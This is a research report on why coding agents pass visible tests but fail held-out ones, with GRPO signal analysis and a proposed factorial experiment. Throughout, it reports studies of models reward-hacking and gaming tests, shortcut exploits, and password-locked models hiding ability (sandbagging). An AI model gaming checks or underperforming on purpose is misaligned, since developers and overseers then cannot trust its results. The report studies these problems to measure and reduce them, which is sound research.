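A model also needs a certain level of ability before it can exploit a test. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning in the same coding environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed its tests 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time. But a larger model doesn't always game more. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), training raised the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 4% to 41%, while the slightly larger Qwen3-8B reached only 17% under the same training.

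A model may appear honest because it did very little. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted flaw in the data that could inflate the visible score. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 20.8%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, and in the rest its rate was 46.8%.

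Harder tasks can lead agents that are already willing to game their tests to actually do so. In Thaman's study, all 13 models used exploits more often on the harder tasks, although the increases for models that started near zero are too small to be reliable individually. Shortcuts also take relatively little work when tasks are long. On the very long tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent that could finish the honest work may still prefer the shortcut.

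Thaman also closed many of the shortcuts, for example by limiting which files agents could read. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If agents had needed the exploits to succeed, success should have fallen by several points. But many of the exploits may have failed the hidden checks anyway, in which case closing them would not have lowered success. Success rates for the runs with exploits would settle this.

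### Helping the agent while the tests stay the same

The most direct way to test the difficulty explanation is to leave the tests unchanged, make the work easier for the agent, and see whether the held-out score rises.

*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović et al., 2026) comes closest to doing this with a supplied design. An agent rebuilt 29 Python libraries with 30% of each library's tests visible and the rest held out. In one condition it had a short statement of the library's purpose, and in the other it also had detailed requirements and an architecture. Both conditions included the names that the tests import, so the agent didn't need the design to learn them.

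| | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose only | 49.8% | 33.7% | 16.1 |
| With requirements and architecture | 51.2% | 35.8% | 15.4 |

The agent divided its code into modules more like the original library's, so it did use the design. But the held-out score rose by only 2.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 5.8), which could easily be chance.

This result doesn't rule out implementation difficulty as a cause. The agent failed half of the visible tests, which it could run any number of times, so it was struggling even where it had a signal. It also used all 1,000 of its steps in 69% of runs, and a design may not help an agent that runs out of steps. The design may also have been poor, since a language model reconstructed it from an outline of the original code, and another model rated such documents only 2.4 to 3.0 out of 5 for correctness.

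More detailed designs can have a much larger effect. In *RealBench* (2026), models passed 16.3% of tests with package and class diagrams, and 3.6% with package diagrams alone. But class diagrams list names and methods, so they may have supplied requirements that the tests depended on, as well as making the work easier. RealBench also doesn't compare results on visible and held-out tests.

Design help can lower scores. Wang and colleagues gave a builder a prescribed list of components and how to connect them in three builds, and no list in three others. With the list, the average score barely changed for agents that translate PDFs, from 39.2 to 40.4, but fell from 29.6 to 7.4 for agents that turn documents into slides. Perhaps the builder spent its effort on components it couldn't finish, but the study doesn't establish why. With the same builder, going from no development cases to two raised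 scores by 34 points on PDFs and 29 on slides, so a little feedback helped far more than a design. The cases also showed the builder what a request looked like, so not all of the improvement came from rewarding the right behaviour.

But feedback did not always lead to a fix. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to existing agents, it received feedback identifying a violated requirement in eight of ten runs. In all eight, the final version still violated that requirement on held-out cases. The model used all five of its submissions in nine of the ten runs. These failures look more like implementation difficulty than a missing optimisation signal.

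More time is the simplest help to give an agent, but it's hard to provide without also giving the agent more feedback. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), Kimi K3 had to write tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. To test whether low scores came from inability or a short deadline, the paper gave it 180 minutes instead of 45, and its scores rose. But the extra time helped mainly by letting the agent run the other model on its drafts and adjust them, which gave it more signal.

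*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) studied agents writing tests that use stand-ins for parts of a program. It reports that with more time, many more of the tests ran, but they still differed from the developers' own in how the stand-ins behaved and what the tests checked. Agents could find out whether a test ran, but apparently had no similar way to check whether it matched the developers' intentions. This is consistent with time helping mainly where there is feedback, though a test can differ from the developers' version and still be good.

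Wang and colleagues also ran a version of their benchmark with a longer time limit, in which the finished agents averaged 70.3 on development cases and 31.5 on held-out ones. The limit applied to each run of a finished agent, not to the builder, and none of the finished agents reached it. The researchers also changed the requirements, so we can't infer from these scores what a builder could do with more time, or whether the gap would remain.

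No study here gives this kind of help on tasks like SpecBench's, where the visible tests cover single features and the hidden tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues varied the model and the number of steps, but never supplied a design or lengthened a step. For the SQL database, the design could be a short description of the record of columns that both joins and groups need. It would need careful wording, because an agent told that joins and groups share a record also learns that they will be combined.

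## When difficulty removes the training signal

Difficulty can cause a shortage of training signal, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a model almost never gets a hard feature to work, it almost never earns the reward for that feature, even when the tests check it. Signal and ability are therefore linked in training, although this report has so far treated them as things a researcher can change separately.

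### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train coding models. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, often eight, and a test suite scores each one, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. As *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains, comparing attempts with each other avoids the cost of training a second model to judge them. Each attempt gets an advantage:

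advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Failed attempts may still differ in useful ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts. Four reached their length limit without running any code, one stopped after a single failed call, and three ran code up to the turn limit but chose a flawed algorithm. GRPO gave all eight an advantage of zero.

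If *p* is the success rate, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

*DRIFT* (2026) calculates that eight attempts at a problem have at least an 83% chance of including both a success and a failure, the mix needed for an update, when the model's success rate is between 20% and 80%. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is about 8%. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that these few updates are also noisy, because each may depend on a single success. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse at points in training where they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (r = −0.86). That correlation is weak evidence of harm, since a worse model would fail more problems anyway.

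Better evidence comes from making the problems easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no successes the "dead zone". After ordinary GRPO training, a model solved only about 35% of the paper's hard reasoning problems, even with 16 tries at each. When the model was given the start of a reference solution, it began to solve many dead-zone problems and could learn from them. The reward still depended only on a correct answer, so reducing the difficulty was enough to restore the signal.

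### When a shortcut is easier to find than a solution

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts, passes with a shortcut in 5%, and fails in the other 94%. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes an honest success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The chance that it includes a shortcut pass is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

| What passes in the group | Share of groups |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.0% |
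| Only shortcuts | 31.3% |
| Only honest solutions | 5.4% |
| Both | 2.3% |

In four out of five groups with a passing attempt, all the passing attempts are shortcuts. In groups where both shortcuts and honest solutions pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the honest ones. Training even makes honest attempts less likely overall, because only about 1% of them earn a reward, compared with 6% of all attempts.

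The imbalance then grows. Once half the attempts in a group pass by using the shortcut, an honest success has an advantage of about +1, down from +2.65 when it was the only pass.

Honest work earned the full reward throughout this example. The model learned the shortcut because the task was hard and the shortcut was an easier way to pass the tests. Closing the shortcut would stop the model from learning it, but about 92% of groups would then provide no training signal. If the honest success rate were 30%, 94% of groups would contain an honest success, and honest passes would outnumber shortcuts by six to one. Larger groups wouldn't solve the problem, because with 64 attempts, 47% of groups would contain an honest success but 96% would contain a shortcut.

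Something like this seems to have happened in *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write GPU kernels that reproduce a reference program and run faster. A 7-billion-parameter model often just called the reference program and failed to learn the task. Baronio and colleagues think these calls were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, because the model couldn't write correct kernels.

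The researchers switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. After training, it wrote a correct kernel for 82% of tasks, up from 56%, when given 16 series of attempts at each. But it had also found a subtler shortcut: rewriting the simple operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones to the existing library. The researchers added stricter checks to stop this. The success therefore came from both greater ability and better tests, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

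Partial credit makes rewards less rare, but it can create new shortcuts. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, that training on hard problems could raise the pass rate on an exploitable checker while the pass rate on a strict checker stayed near zero. However, their prompts had described the exploits.

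Harder tasks don't always favour the shortcut, because they can make the shortcut harder too. *Countdown-Code* found less gaming on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and suggests that the hacks were harder for the models to carry out. Difficulty favours the shortcut only if it lowers the shortcut's success rate by less than it lowers the success rate of honest attempts.

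### What training added in ExecCritic

Tao and colleagues, whose comparison of test feedback was discussed earlier, also trained Qwen-3.5-35B separately to write tests and to repair code. The table shows the share of tasks for which the model wrote a valid test, with validity defined as before.

| Training for test writing | Valid tests on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| 5,000 demonstrations | 39.6% |
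| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 62.2% |

When Tao and colleagues skipped the stronger model's demonstrations and began reinforcement learning from the base model, the reward stayed low and unstable. They attribute this to invalid submissions and to groups in which every attempt scored zero.

That explanation is plausible, but the base model's successes weren't extremely rare. If it had a 22.2% chance of success on every task, about 87% of groups of eight would contain a success. The actual share may have been different, because its successes probably clustered on the easier tasks and the training tasks came from a different collection. The reward was also −0.2 for no valid submission and 0 for a valid submission with a wrong test, so training on some groups could teach the model to make valid submissions without teaching it anything about correct tests.

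The model could already write correct tests for more than a fifth of the benchmark tasks, so the unsuccessful run doesn't show that it lacked the ability. But 5,000 demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a lot, so the success that followed may partly reflect ability the model gained from them.

The rise from 39.6% to 62.2% is better evidence of what the model could do after the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own attempts, so some of them must have been good enough to build on. But 200 rounds of updates could also have combined small improvements into a new skill. Doubling the demonstrations to 10,000 had added nothing, so a researcher who stopped there might have mistaken 39.6% for the limit of the model's ability.

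Another set of demonstrations, from GPT-5.6 with its reasoning left out, brought the model to 35.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised this only to 36.2%. The version trained on the other teacher's demonstrations started reinforcement learning with a similar success rate but gained 22.6 points. The chance of a success in each group can't explain such a large difference. Tao and colleagues suggest that seeing the other teacher's reasoning helped the model improve later, but the teachers differed in other ways and each result comes from a single run.

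Repair training raised the share of tasks solved without test feedback from 61.2% to 68.3%, which removed about 18% of the model's failures. The training tasks again came from a different collection, and the original model solved each of them less than 40% of the time. The improvement therefore carried over to new tasks, and a model of this size can evidently learn to solve some tasks it previously failed. We don't know whether training drew out an existing skill or taught a new one, and the result doesn't show that the remaining 31.7% of tasks were too hard for the model. Standard repair training, which didn't teach the model to revise its work using test results, reached a similar 68.7% on first patches.

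### Fine-tuning as a test of ability

If a model learns to do something well from a few examples, it probably already had most of the necessary ability. To test this inference, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

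One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance on tasks that required long answers, including programming. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. In one test, very small models trained from scratch with a password needed two to four times as much data as those locked after their initial training. Poor demonstrations did not recover full performance, however many the researchers used.

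Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability on programming tasks, but did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated one that rarely produced a correct solution. Training made little progress there, even though the model had the ability and Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded correct answers. They used methods other than GRPO, but these also need some correct attempts to learn from. A model that fails to improve under reinforcement learning may therefore have an ability it hardly ever uses.

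*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models. According to its summary, fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt or supplying the start of the answer worked reasonably well, and changing the model's internal activations was ineffective. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. A coding agent has no password, and its unused skills may be much harder to trigger.

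*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning. That few parameters can't store much new knowledge, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes a measure, excess description length (EDL), that works with ordinary training. For each training example, the finished model's average error on new examples is subtracted from the model's prediction error just before it trained on that example. EDL is the sum of these differences, in bits.

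Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and their error falls from 5 bits to 0.5. The first has an error of 5 bits on the first two examples and 0.5 on the rest, which gives an EDL of 9 bits. The second improves steadily, so its EDL is about 225 bits. Training probably just drew out an ability the first model already had, while the second had much more to learn. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to tasks such as arithmetic and science questions and found that drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one.

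A quick gain can still be misleading because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a model often learns the required answer format first, which improves its score before it gets better at the task. A coding agent can also learn a requirement from an example, as it can from a supplied design.

A slow gain is ambiguous too. In ExecCritic, test writing rose gradually, to about 27% with 1,000 demonstrations and 35% with 3,000, which looks more like teaching a new skill than unlocking an existing one. But the password-locked models also needed hundreds of examples to answer multiple-choice questions they could certainly answer. The type of training doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that demonstrations can teach new behaviour, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

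### Whether more accurate tests in training help

If inaccurate tests teach models to write bad code, more accurate tests should improve held-out scores. Tests can be inaccurate by accepting wrong programs or by rejecting correct ones.

The most carefully controlled study of tests that accept wrong programs found almost no effect on held-out scores. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises. One version of each model was rewarded using the original suite, with about three tests per exercise, and the other using a separate suite with about 105 per exercise. After 400 steps, the main model scored only 0.2 points higher on held-out tasks when trained with the larger suite (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7).

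The weaker suite gave the main model 8.4 points more reward during training. Across the three models, every passing program failed the larger suite in 12% to 14% of groups where anything passed. But about half of these failures among the main model's rewarded programs had other explanations, such as faults in the extra tests. The genuine errors didn't become more common as training continued, and the models had made similar ones before it began. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* concludes that the tests mostly failed to correct existing mistakes and didn't teach new ones. It found no deliberate hacks. The result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

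Two studies reported larger effects. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), adding training problems with weak tests led to a sudden drop in held-out accuracy partway through training, while adding problems whose tests might reject correct code stopped progress early. The researchers added whole sets of unfiltered problems, so other differences between the problems may have contributed. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) changed the tests and the system that ran them but kept the other training settings the same. Better tests led to more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems.

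More accurate tests seem to help most when the old ones rejected correct code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real software projects. They used language models to look for requirements missing from the task descriptions, then confirmed suspected faults by running alternative fixes. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on several sets of 512 tasks and averaged three runs for each set.

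| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with those never solved replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks, with extra tests to catch wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks were about as hard as the original ones but led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The extra tests meant to catch wrong fixes made no detectable difference. They caught only a quarter of the known type of error, and the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes, so the comparison could have missed a real improvement.

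In ExecCritic, training the repair agent with official tests instead of generated ones raised its final score from 70.9% to 72.6% and its first-patch score by 0.7 points. More accurate tests may have helped, but both gains are small.

These studies provide more evidence about correctness than about gaming. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that agents still looked for shortcuts after researchers had reduced known leaks in the training environment, such as answers left in a project's history, so they added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour during training. Better tests may not be enough to prevent gaming if an agent can find the answer elsewhere.

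The SWE-Gym audit also shows that faulty tests can easily be mistaken for difficulty. Of the tasks in the original training set that the model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks doesn't remove the faulty tests that most affect training, because a task the model always fails contributes almost nothing to GRPO training. Nearly a fifth of the groups that did affect training came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved.

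In one of these groups, all eight attempts added the warning the task asked for. Two passed because they reproduced from the original project a sentence that the task description didn't include. Four others failed only because they worded the warning differently, so training rewarded the wording.

Zhang and colleagues repaired some faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. The model then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each task. Its results did not change on tasks that they remeasured without repairing. On one task, adding one sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

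## An experiment that varies signal and ability together

Most experiments so far change either the agent's signal or its ability, but not both. Adding tests gives the agent more signal but no more ability, and supplying a design gives it more ability but little more signal. If an agent needs both to improve, each change will seem to do very little on its own.

### When two small effects hide a large one

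Suppose a researcher runs the SQL task under four conditions. The visible test suite is either the ordinary one or a richer one that includes composition tests. The agent works either unaided or with implementation help, which is a written design for the shared record of columns. The table gives invented held-out scores, averaged over many runs.

| | No help | Implementation help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 55% | 62% |
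| Richer tests | 60% | 90% |

Richer tests alone add 5 points, and help alone adds 7. If the two effects simply added up, the agent would score 67% with both. It scores 90%, and the difference is the interaction:

90 − 60 − 62 + 55 = 23 points

This could happen because an agent with composition tests but no design would see the failing queries and patch them one at a time. With a design but no composition tests, it would write the shared record but never find the bugs in it. It would need both to produce a working record.

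If the visible score is 95%, the gap starts at 40 points. A researcher who tried only the richer tests would recover 5 points and might blame difficulty for the other 35. But the same tests recover 28 points if the agent already has the design, so a gap that survives richer tests doesn't prove that difficulty is the only cause. The share of the gap that missing signal explains also depends on whether the agent has the design.

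The formula for an interaction varies between fields. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also subtracts the separate effects from the combined result. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) halves this difference, so its formula would give 11.5 points here instead of 23.

Interactions can also be negative. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had GPT-5.2 translate 400 theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They tried every combination of three tools: compiler feedback, a search for definitions, and drafts from a specialised model. Search raised the share of faithful translations from 24.5% to 36.0% when the agent had drafts but no feedback, but only from 58.75% to 60.5% when it had both. The interaction is −9.75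 points, so feedback and search partly substituted for each other.

Without the drafts, the interaction is −12.5 points, but that figure is less reliable because the condition with no tools was a single call to the model, while an agent in the other conditions could take many steps.

*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) crosses two models with two methods of repairing code and finds a small interaction. The better method led by 22.2 points with one model and 18.5 with the other. Researchers therefore have to measure an interaction's size and direction rather than assume them.

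### Six arms and three suites

An experiment on missing signal and difficulty needs the four conditions in the table and two controls.

| Arm | Visible tests | Added to the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single-feature tests | Nothing |
| Richer tests | Single-feature and composition tests | Nothing |
| Help | Single-feature tests | A design |
| Both | Single-feature and composition tests | A design |
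| Placebo | Single-feature tests, with as many extra ones as there are composition tests in the richer suite | Nothing |
| Prompt-only | Single-feature tests | A sentence stating the requirement |

The experiment uses three suites: the ordinary visible tests, the composition tests that provide added signal, and composition tests that no agent sees. One person can write all the composition tests from the specification and split them at random between the added and unseen suites. Those two suites then cover the same kind of behaviour, and an agent that merely fits the cases it was shown gains little on the unseen tests. For the SQL task, a researcher might write 200 new queries and put 100 in each composition suite. The reference implementation should pass all 200.

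Every arm gets the same budget of time, steps and model output, so extra work can't explain a higher score. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) shows why equal budgets matter. In the study, small code models got four new attempts under each condition at problems on which eight earlier attempts had all failed the public tests. Given their failed code and facts from running it, the models solved 26 of 290 cases, compared with 8 when given only the failed code. But they also solved 26 when they started afresh with no feedback. Without the fresh-start condition, the feedback would have looked much more valuable than it was.

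İşcan also used a placebo that replaced the facts with generic bullet points in the same layout. The models solved 15 more cases with the real facts than with the placebo, so the content of the feedback mattered, not just its layout. The facts seem mainly to have undone the harm from showing the failed code. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger agents may use feedback better.

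In the SQL experiment, the placebo arm tests whether any larger suite would have helped as much as composition tests. But extra material can hurt performance. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model that saw solutions to unrelated problems was 16 points less accurate than one that solved each problem afresh. More than half of its wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. If the placebo lowers the SQL score, comparing the composition tests only with the placebo will overstate their benefit, so researchers should compare them with the ordinary arm too.

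The placebo also can't fully match the richer tests, because an agent will probably pass most of the extra single-feature tests right away, whereas it keeps working when composition tests fail. Researchers should therefore record how much of its budget the agent uses in each arm.

The prompt-only arm states the requirement, for instance that GROUP BY must work after a join, without adding a test that rewards it. It is also a fairer baseline for the help arm, because the design given in that arm reveals the same requirement. If the agent scores 62% in both arms, the design may only have reminded it of the requirement.

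The rule for choosing the final program should be the same in every arm. The simplest rule is to score the last version the agent submits, as SpecBench's Linear search loop does. Added tests then can't raise the score just by changing which draft is scored. A fixed rule also stops researchers from picking a good run after seeing the results, a practice that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against.

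The highest-scoring runs are the most likely to have broken the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores.

Finally, an agent in any arm may stop and report what it couldn't build, so it has an alternative to taking a shortcut when it gets stuck. Researchers still score its program, but they count these cases separately from failures that the agent reported as finished work.

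### Checking that only the intended factor changed

A sound design can still fail in practice. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes experiments meant to compare agents with and without memory. The system saved memories that nothing read, so neither group had any memory. In another comparison, memory raised scores by 1 point when both groups had the same fix for a fault in reading the answers. The benefit had appeared to be 37 points because the researchers had fixed the fault for only one group.

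In the SQL experiment, researchers should check the logs to confirm that the agent ran the added tests and opened the design. They should also compare the exact inputs to each arm, as Ma and colleagues did by computing a digital fingerprint of the instructions each run received.

The order of the runs matters too, because hosted models and servers change over time. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, the group with memory always ran first, while the servers became about 3.5 times slower over several days. *SpecPath* (2026) avoids this problem by running its conditions in random order within each round of repeats.

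### How many runs each arm needs

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, argue that a single run can't describe an agent whose results vary. The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common approximation for comparing two arms:

runs per arm = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

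This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points between runs and the difference is 10 points, each arm needs 16 × 225 / 100 = 36 runs. Much smaller comparisons are unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker of two agents came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

The 15 points is an assumption. It can look too high beside published figures for whole benchmarks, because averaging over many tasks hides most of the variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.8 points in the overall score. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points overall corresponds to about 1.5 × √500, or 34 points,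 on a single pass-or-fail task.

Other benchmarks show the same contrast. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points over five runs, but half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Researchers should therefore estimate the spread from pilot runs on the task they plan to study. If the standard deviation for SpecBench's C compiler is 30 points, which seems plausible, detecting a 10-point difference would take 144 runs per arm.

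Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences because they combine the noise from four arms. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) points out that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, which is the average effect of one factor across both settings of the other. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many runs.

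With 36 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the interaction is 5 points. Detecting an interaction of 23 points would take only 14 runs per arm, but detecting one of 10 points would take about 72. As *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains, the number of runs needed also depends on whether one factor weakens, removes or reverses the other's effect, so researchers should write down the pattern they expect before choosing a sample size.

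### What the experiment would cost

Zhao and colleagues report spending $38,904 on 2,046 SpecBench runs, about $19 each. At that price, 36 runs in each of the four main arms would cost roughly $2,700 per task, and all six arms would cost about $4,100. But the cost varies greatly by agent.

| Agent | Cost per run | Four arms | Six arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | $51 | $7,300 | $10,900 |
| Claude Code | $3 | $460 | $690 |
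| OpenCode | $2 | $290 | $430 |

The $19 average is approximate, because the figures for the three agents add up to only 1,912 runs and $33,458. Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 with one agent tool and $1.86 with another, mostly because the first tool reused stored input and the second rarely did.

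Running all six arms on all 30 SpecBench tasks would cost about $123,000 at the average price, three times as much as the original study. It would make more sense to start with three tasks: the SQL database, where added tests seemed to help; the C compiler, where they seemed to hurt; and one task where the gap barely changed.

### What each result would mean

Before the runs start, researchers need to decide what counts as an effect. One reasonable rule is to call an effect clear if its 95% interval excludes zero, and small if the interval lies between −10 and +10 points. Any other effect is uncertain. With 36 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for the difference between two arms extends about 7 points either way.

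| Result on the unseen tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Richer tests clearly raise the score and clearly beat the placebo and prompt-only arms; help has a small effect with either suite | Missing signal |
| Help clearly raises the score with either suite and clearly beats the prompt-only arm; richer tests have a small effect | Implementation difficulty |
| The interaction is clearly positive | Both causes matter, and fixing one may achieve little |
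| Richer tests and help each clearly raise the score, but clearly add less in combination | Either remedy works, so the result doesn't identify one cause |
| The prompt-only arm clearly rises, and its difference from the richer-tests arm is small | The agent had the ability and mainly needed the requirement pointed out |
| The placebo arm clearly rises, and its difference from the richer-tests arm is small | A larger suite helped, whether or not it tested combinations |
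| All the effects are small | Difficulty is likely, unless the help was poor or the tests were faulty |
| Richer tests clearly lower the score | The added tests did harm, perhaps by taking up time or by being wrong |
| An effect needed for the conclusion is uncertain, or the agent didn't use the added tests or design | Cannot tell |

In the invented example, richer tests without help add 5 points, but the interval is about −2 to 12, so this effect is uncertain. The interval for the interaction is about 13 to 33 points, which is far enough above zero to conclude that both causes matter.

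A clearly negative interaction should be interpreted with care because scores cannot exceed 100%. If richer tests alone raise the score from 55% to 92%, adding help can raise it by at most 8 more points, no matter how much help improves the score without those tests.

"Cannot tell" is a legitimate result, but it isn't evidence of no effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compared error rates when a model received relevant or irrelevant codes. The equivalence range, set in advance, was a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The ratio was 0.91, but its 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 2.5, so the paper reported that it had shown neither a difference nor an equivalence.

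### Why the answer can change with the next model

The experiment gives an answer for only one agent, task and budget, and the same change can help one agent far more than another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced a model with a larger one from the same family and measured how well the resulting programs ranked late flights above punctual ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.0152 with one agent tool and 0.0055 with another. On flights from a later year, the difference between the two gains was no longer clear.

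Adding signal can have equally uneven effects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, telling agents only that verification had failed and giving them one round of repair raised the share of 20-request chains they completed by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

The most useful kind of support also depends on the task. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents several kinds of support for setting up scientific simulations. For a fluid-dynamics simulator, the most useful was a check that stopped the agent from finishing while files were missing. For a molecular simulator, reference notes and search helped more, because agents usually produced complete files but chose wrong values.

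A larger budget could change the answer for the SQL database by giving the agent time to work out the shared record itself. A stronger model might work it out within the original budget. Suppose that model scores 58% with ordinary tests, 60% with help, 88% with richer tests and 91% with both (again, invented numbers). The interaction falls from 23 points to 1, and missing signal explains almost all of a gap that previously had two causes.
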